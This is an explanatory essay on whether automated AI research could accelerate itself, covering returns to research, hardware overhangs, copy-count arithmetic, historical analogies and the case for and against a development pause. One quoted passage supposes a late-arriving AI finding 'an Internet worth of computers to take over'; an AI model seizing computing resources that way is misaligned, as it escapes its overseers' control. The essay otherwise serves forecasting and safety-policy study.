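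The condition is then 1 × (effect of one point on research effort) × 6.5 > 1, so one extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate were right, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

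The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, a figure from the kind of statistical study that Whitfill has criticised. If the true rate is tenfold, which is Ho's best guess for all kinds of training, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If the rate is 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42%. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but its conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction.

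Faster progress may also be temporary if AI systems can improve only some parts of the software. If two processes each account for half the cost of a training run, and AI systems can make only one of them more efficient, the whole run can become at most twice as efficient. Some early evidence fits this pattern. When METR had AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT training, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly.

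### Algorithms for a fixed number of chips

These models usually multiply algorithm quality by compute, so a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. When A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A, to 1,000, leaves capability at 100 because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising only T, to 20, gives 200, and raising both to 20 gives 400. If research worked this way, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without improving the next model.

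They offer this as an extreme version of the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains depend on scale. They also suggest another explanation for the finding, which is that developers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Nobody had much reason to look for a method that needed a thousand times more compute than existed, or could have tested one. Researchers who expected to have the same chips for years would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories do now.

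If this is right, the historical record understates how far software could go on fixed hardware. But good small-scale methods may not exist, even if researchers have a reason to look for them. Academic researchers have had that reason for years, and small models have improved much less than large ones. But there have been few academic researchers compared with the workforce that automated research might supply.

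### A late idea and plentiful hardware

The number of automated researchers at the start depends on how many chips exist when somebody finds the right software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what follows if the software arrives after hardware has become cheap. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, reports their conclusion that an early transition to machine intelligence is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software comes before cheap hardware, AI Impacts expects the first powerful system to be very expensive, so such systems would remain rare.

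A speaker quoted in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) expected the arrival of AI to be dramatic if it came late. The first AI would then probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence needs, and would find "an Internet worth of computers to take over".

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and runs them at 10% utilisation:

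100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^19 useful FLOP/s

If a new program needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to work at human speed, the company can run 500,000 copies. If the copies run all 168 hours of the week, they do the work of about two million people with 40-hour jobs.

The result depends mostly on how much computing power each copy needs, and the figure used here is close to the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At his high estimate, the same chips would run only 100 copies.

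Memory could matter as much. If the program is as large as Llama 3.1 405B and fills 16 chips, each group of 16 chips in the example runs 80 copies, which works only if all 80 share the same parameters. A program that learned on the job by changing its own parameters might need a full set for each copy, and the company could then run only 6,250 copies.

### Does heavy use leave any slack?

An overhang can exist even when few chips are idle, as in 2026, when AI companies were short of them. AI Impacts' definition requires only that owners *can* divert chips to the new program, and a company with a program that did the work of expert researchers would have good reason to take chips away from less valuable jobs. Developers already do this on a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the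 six months before July 2026.

An overhang of AI researchers speeds up research much less, however, if the company has to take the chips to run them from its experiments. Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers uses 200,000 chips for experiments and has another 100,000 spare, on which it runs 500,000 AI researchers as good as its own. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal weights, research speeds up by a factor of 4.6. If the company has no spare chips and gives up half its experimental compute to run the same 500,000 AI researchers, research speeds up by a factor of only 2.4.

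Chess suggests that being able to run many copies of a program need not bring a sudden jump in ability. By hippke's two estimates, a home computer of 1994 or of 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level with the right program. Programs for home computers reached that level around 2006, when many machines could run them at once, which made this an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. Yet the strength of the best programs rose fairly smoothly, because it came from many improvements over many years rather than a single idea.

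Deep learning is a more ambiguous case. Researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, a type of chip that companies had developed for video games, so the hardware was ready before most researchers saw its value for neural networks. The compute used to train important systems then began to grow much faster. Developers could probably increase their spending so quickly partly because suitable chips were already on sale, but the expansion still took years.

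In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had paused while their inputs improved and then jumped back to the earlier trend. He found no clear example. This is a reason to doubt that overhangs usually cause jumps, but it is weaker evidence about software that could do research, because such software could help design its successor, unlike a faster car or a stronger chess program.

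### Would a pause make an overhang larger?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they think it would create a larger overhang. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If developers stopped training larger models for three years while the stock kept growing at that rate, it would grow about 36-fold. When the pause ended, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could immediately attempt a training run 36 times as large. Society would face several years of progress in a few months, with less time to notice problems in one model before the next arrived.

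Research on algorithms could pile up as well. Barnett's results suggest that a ban on large training runs would leave many useful experiments legal. If many of the new methods worked best at large scale, their full effect would appear only when large runs resumed. In the formula with min(A, T), A would grow far beyond T, and then T would rise all at once.

Supporters of a pause reply that chip production would not continue as before. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to train and sell better models, and many would cancel orders if they could not. Demand for existing models would keep some factories busy, so growth might slow but not stop. A government that could enforce a pause in training could also limit chip production, which would keep the overhang from growing.

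Developers would also have trouble using 36 times as much compute at once. Training tends to break down as models grow, so a developer that skipped several sizes would have to solve many new problems at the same time, and would probably start with smaller runs.

Hardware also builds up without a pause, because the chips that train a powerful system can run many copies of it afterwards. A world that never paused would probably have at least as many chips on any given date as one that did, and better software to run on them. A pause could make the later rise steeper, but that rise would start later and from a lower level.

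Whether that is a good exchange depends on what people do with the extra time. If they learn how to make powerful systems safe or set up ways to control them, three years of preparation could be worth a faster transition afterwards. If they can learn these things only by working with more capable models, most of the delay would be wasted. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks some loss of speed is probably worth the added safety. He also expects compute limits to need accompanying legal restrictions, because small experiments would otherwise keep producing better algorithms.
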